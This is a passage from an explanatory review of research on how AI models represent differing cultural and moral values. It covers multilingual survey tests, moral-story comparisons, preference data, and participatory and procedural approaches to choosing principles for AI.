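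The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Nine of their ten most frequently mentioned values were also in people's top ten. But the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. When the researchers gave models a sample of the values that people tend to raise on each topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3 percent. But Reddit commenters aren't typical of any country's public, so a model that matched them perfectly could still be unrepresentative.

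### Answers in different languages

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether GPT-4o mini gives answers closer to a country's opinion when asked in that country's language, as might be expected of a model trained on a lot of text in, say, Turkish or Japanese. They used questions from two international surveys, such as whether abortion, the death penalty or cheating on taxes can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each question ten times in every language used in the surveys and compared the averages with the answers of people in each country.

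The model's answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. In nearly every language, the model condemned tax cheating and bribery more strongly than people did. On abortion, divorce and similar questions, its answers stayed close to the range found in Western countries. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

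Language is only a rough substitute for country, which limits what this comparison can show. A question in Spanish didn't indicate whether it came from Spain or Mexico, so the model's answers couldn't reflect a difference between them. A user who mentioned living in Mexico might get a different answer.

Telling a model which country to answer for doesn't solve the problem either. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave a standard moral questionnaire to small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and told them which of 19 cultures to answer for. He found that the models generally understated the differences between cultures. Larger models weren't reliably better. The large version of Mistral matched people much more closely than the small one, but the small version of Qwen did better than the large one.

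Results like these can also depend on the test. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues, who found that a model's apparent cultural values can result from how researchers design the survey.

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used stories instead of survey questions. From Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, one reader may learn that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated them into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people who spoke the language and lived in a matching region wrote down the moral, giving 588 morals. Wu and Piper then had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models do the same, and used software to measure how similar the morals were in meaning.

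GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that were at least as close to a typical person's as another person's were. But their morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals used the word "justice." Morals from two of the smaller models varied more than people's did, probably because the models wrote worse morals.

The differences between languages were also tiny in the morals people wrote. Two people's morals had an average similarity of 0.42 if they used different languages and about 0.01 more if they used the same one, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the variety that the models missed was therefore between individuals, which fits the evidence that values vary mainly within countries. Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people from their own region, possibly because a bland moral can appeal to almost everyone by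 leaving out whatever they would disagree about.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better. The studies tested models with questionnaires and short tasks, so they don't show how a model would behave in a long conversation with someone who had explained her situation.

### What preferences reveal about values

Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, but these choices may reveal little about values. Yao and colleagues examined PRISM, an existing collection of conversations in which people picked one answer over another and explained why. They used only the conversations about values or controversial topics, and had a language model sort the explanations.

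Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness, 29.5 percent factual accuracy and 17.4 percent fluency. Many people gave more than one reason. People weren't consistently more likely to mention values when the two answers expressed very different values. They did so in 5.7 percent of explanations for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, 15.5 percent for the next quarter, and 10.4 percent for the quarter with the least similar values.

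The 11.4 percent may be too low, because someone who likes an answer that shares her values might call it helpful. Even so, the result is a problem for training. A grader who believes workers should be paid by output might choose a clear explanation of why each worker should get $60 over a clumsy explanation of why one should get $90 and the other $30. The training process would then record a preference for equal shares that the grader doesn't have.

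### A fixed floor with local variation above it

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should aim to solve the user's real problem competently, within limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law that are the same everywhere. Within those limits, a model could adopt local conventions and take account of real differences in values, such as how much people rely on their families in old age. It shouldn't help someone pay a bribe, even where bribery is common. It could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

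The proposal would prevent some serious harms of following local majorities. Kazeev and Phan point out that hundreds of millions of people approve of hitting children or of segregation by caste, and that a model can't represent those views faithfully without endorsing practices that AI companies publicly reject.

One could object that the floor also reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defense of it comes from within some tradition, but they reply that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against reality, and honesty against what the model itself treats as likely to be true.

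This answer works fairly well for accuracy but less well for honesty. Tests can show that a model said something it had reason to think false, but they can't establish that a polite falsehood is wrong or that a doctor who says nothing about a terminal illness is being dishonest. Kazeev and Phan count strategically incomplete answers as dishonest if their purpose is to win approval. They also let a model choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor would, so someone still has to decide when careful timing becomes concealment.

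The floor also doesn't settle how to divide the bonus. Equality, equity and need are all compatible with honesty and the law, and no outside benchmark shows that any of them is correct. Kazeev and Phan recommend that a model present the range of reasonable views in such cases, but that doesn't help a system that has to make the payment itself.

### Asking people about particular cases

Another approach is to collect values in specific situations and let people compare them. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried a method called moral graph elicitation with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each participant how a model should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion, and helped them describe what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one of these values to another and said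 whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a graph whose arrows point toward the values participants considered wiser.

About 89 percent of the participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked first. This is encouraging because some of the requests were deliberately divisive. The method records reasons along with verdicts, which avoids some of the problems with simple preferences.

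But the participants all came from one country and considered only three requests. The method also depends on people agreeing about which value is wiser. In the bonus case, one value might be to notice who did the work and another to notice who is struggling. If A's defenders think the first is wiser and B's defenders think the second is, the graph has no clear arrow between them. Developers would also need to repeat the process for many kinds of request, because people's priorities change with the topic.

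### Richer descriptions of values

Some researchers think the main problem is that developers describe values too briefly. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it because jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the good of the community, so a system given only that value has no basis for choosing between them. Tzeng and Dignum think developers need concrete definitions that connect values to behavior.

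Li describes a related proposal by Edelman and colleagues for "thick" models of value, which would include a justification for treating something as a norm. A system could then distinguish a value that people endorse for good reasons from a habit that comes from manipulation or addiction. The essay *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* argues that developers rely on thin ideas such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and that they should also train models to respect dignity, recognition and other values with more content.

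Li and the essay both use Williams's distinction between thick and thin terms, but Li gives "honest" as an example of a thick term, while the essay treats honesty as a thin one. In practice, how much content the word has depends on how fully a developer explains it. Anthropic's ban on white lies gives honesty a lot of content, so many people would reject the ban as a rule for themselves.

This is the main difficulty with richer descriptions. People would resist a definition of fairness detailed enough to settle the bonus in the same way. Richer descriptions can protect people from some bad norms, but somebody still has to choose which description to use.

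### Fair procedures

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task was to find fair principles for AI that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, and that developers didn't need to discover the true morality. He discussed three ways to find such principles: looking for an overlapping consensus among people with different moral views, choosing principles without knowing one's own position in society, and combining people's views through voting or other methods.

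In one experiment that He and colleagues describe, participants chose principles for an AI system without knowing how the principles would affect them. They became more concerned about fairness and more willing to protect whoever was worst off. This could be a reason to trust the procedure, but a defender of equity might object that it favors B from the start.

In another project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. One statement was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out many of the conflicts and kept statements with enough support across different groups of voters. *Thin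 Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* objects that looking only for common ground removes contested principles, however much they matter to a minority. It adds that many of the surviving principles, such as an instruction to choose the "most acceptable" response, were too vague to apply consistently.

Li warns that participation puts the burden on communities to work out and explain their values, which is harder where people lack the institutions to do so. Kazeev and Phan worry that a participatory procedure may approve harmful values if enough participants hold them.

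Even a fair procedure for choosing principles doesn't control how graders later interpret them. Courts publish their rulings, follow earlier ones and allow appeals, but He and colleagues point out that AI training has no comparable safeguards. If a grader reads "be fair" as "pay by output" during training, B will probably never find out and has no way to appeal.
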